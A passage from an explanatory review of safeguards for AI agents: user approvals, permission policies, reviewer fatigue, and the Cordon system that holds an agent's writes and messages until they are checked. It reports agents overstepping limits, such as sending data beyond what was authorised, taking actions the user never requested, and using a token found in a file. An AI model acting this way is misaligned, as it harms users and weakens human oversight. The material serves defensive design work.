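Many of the unsafe requests looked correct on their own. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent then asks to send that auditor a report it built from raw invoices. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the reviewer needs to know where the report's contents came from. The last prompt in the table includes this information explicitly. Its advantage over the full log is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

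Users could instead set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. The share was about 20 percentage points lower among people who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

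The rules decided few actions in advance, because 114 of the 140 were "ask". When the system asked about actions that went too far, the rules group approved 66.8% of them, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action individually. Yan's study does not explain the difference, and the researcher added some participants to the rules group after the random assignment. People may also have wanted some of the actions that went too far. In the group that decided on every action, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but 35% let the agent read private messages.

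Two other papers explain why individual approvals work badly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make a command's effect clear. Even attentive reviewers disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

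Asking users for approval less often, and at better moments, may help. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate points in a long task reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of its 48 participants preferred this. That study measured efficiency more than security. PAuth asks for one approval of the whole task, which could replace many prompts, since 44 of its 100 tasks needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five. But its security depends on users reviewing every task carefully. In Anthropic's data, users rejected plans more often than single calls, which suggests that they examine plans more closely, though they may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

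### Holding writes until the end of the task

A system can also let an agent work without interruption but delay the consequences. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, borrow the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes either takes effect together or not at all. In their example, an agent investigating a system failure reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Cordon handles the task as follows:

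1. It applies changes to local files in a separate copy. The agent can read the changed files, but the originals stay as they were.
2. It puts messages and other external actions in an outbox instead of sending them.
3. It records which results the agent used to produce each change or message.
4. When the agent has finished, it checks the whole task against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the operator's policy.
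5. If everything passes, it applies the file changes and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards them.

In the example, the Slack message is derived from a log that contains the key, so Cordon can stop it even if the summary paraphrases the secret. The record of sources serves the same purpose as ChainCaps's data budgets, but Cordon can also cancel file changes made before the forbidden step.

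Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows, and an unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all of them. Simplified versions of existing defences prevented the effect in 14 workflows, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. The comparison favours Cordon because the researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that transactions address. On two benchmarks of ordinary work, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

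Undoing local changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue its work afterwards in all 15 trials. With Git's ordinary restore command, untracked files were left behind and the agent could not continue in any of the trials. Cordon's approvals increased the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the user approved every risky workflow. When the user rejected them all, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped sooner.

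Web APIs are harder to handle this way than local files. Cordon can hold a request to change a calendar, but it has no copy of the calendar service in which to try the change. The agent may also need the service's reply before it can continue. For example, an agent that creates an event and then invites guests needs the event's identifier, which does not exist until the service has received the request. Cordon also covers only the tools it can monitor.

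A service can add its own delay, as Railway now does for deletions. This protects against callers that bypass the agent's software, including an agent that uses a token it found in a file.

Once Cordon has released an external action, it can no longer undo it. It keeps a record, and someone may be able to compensate with another action. How much that helps depends on the effect:

| Effect | Before release | After release |
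|---|---|---|
| Local file change | Discard the separate copy | Restore an older version, if one exists |
| Moved meeting | Cancel the request | Move it back, although guests may have changed their plans |
| Deletion at an outside service | Cancel the request | Recover the data, if the service kept a copy |
| Payment | Cancel the request | Request a refund or reversal, which may fail |
| Email or public post | Cancel the message | Send a correction or remove the post, although people may have read it |
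| Disclosure of private data | Block the request | Replace any exposed passwords or keys; the recipient still has everything else |

Disclosure is the hardest of these to hold back, because even a read request can leak data in its web address, so delaying only writes would miss it. Cordon includes network requests among the effects it can hold, but an agent cannot use a page while the request for it is held. If a task requires browsing, the operator has to decide in advance which sites the agent may contact.
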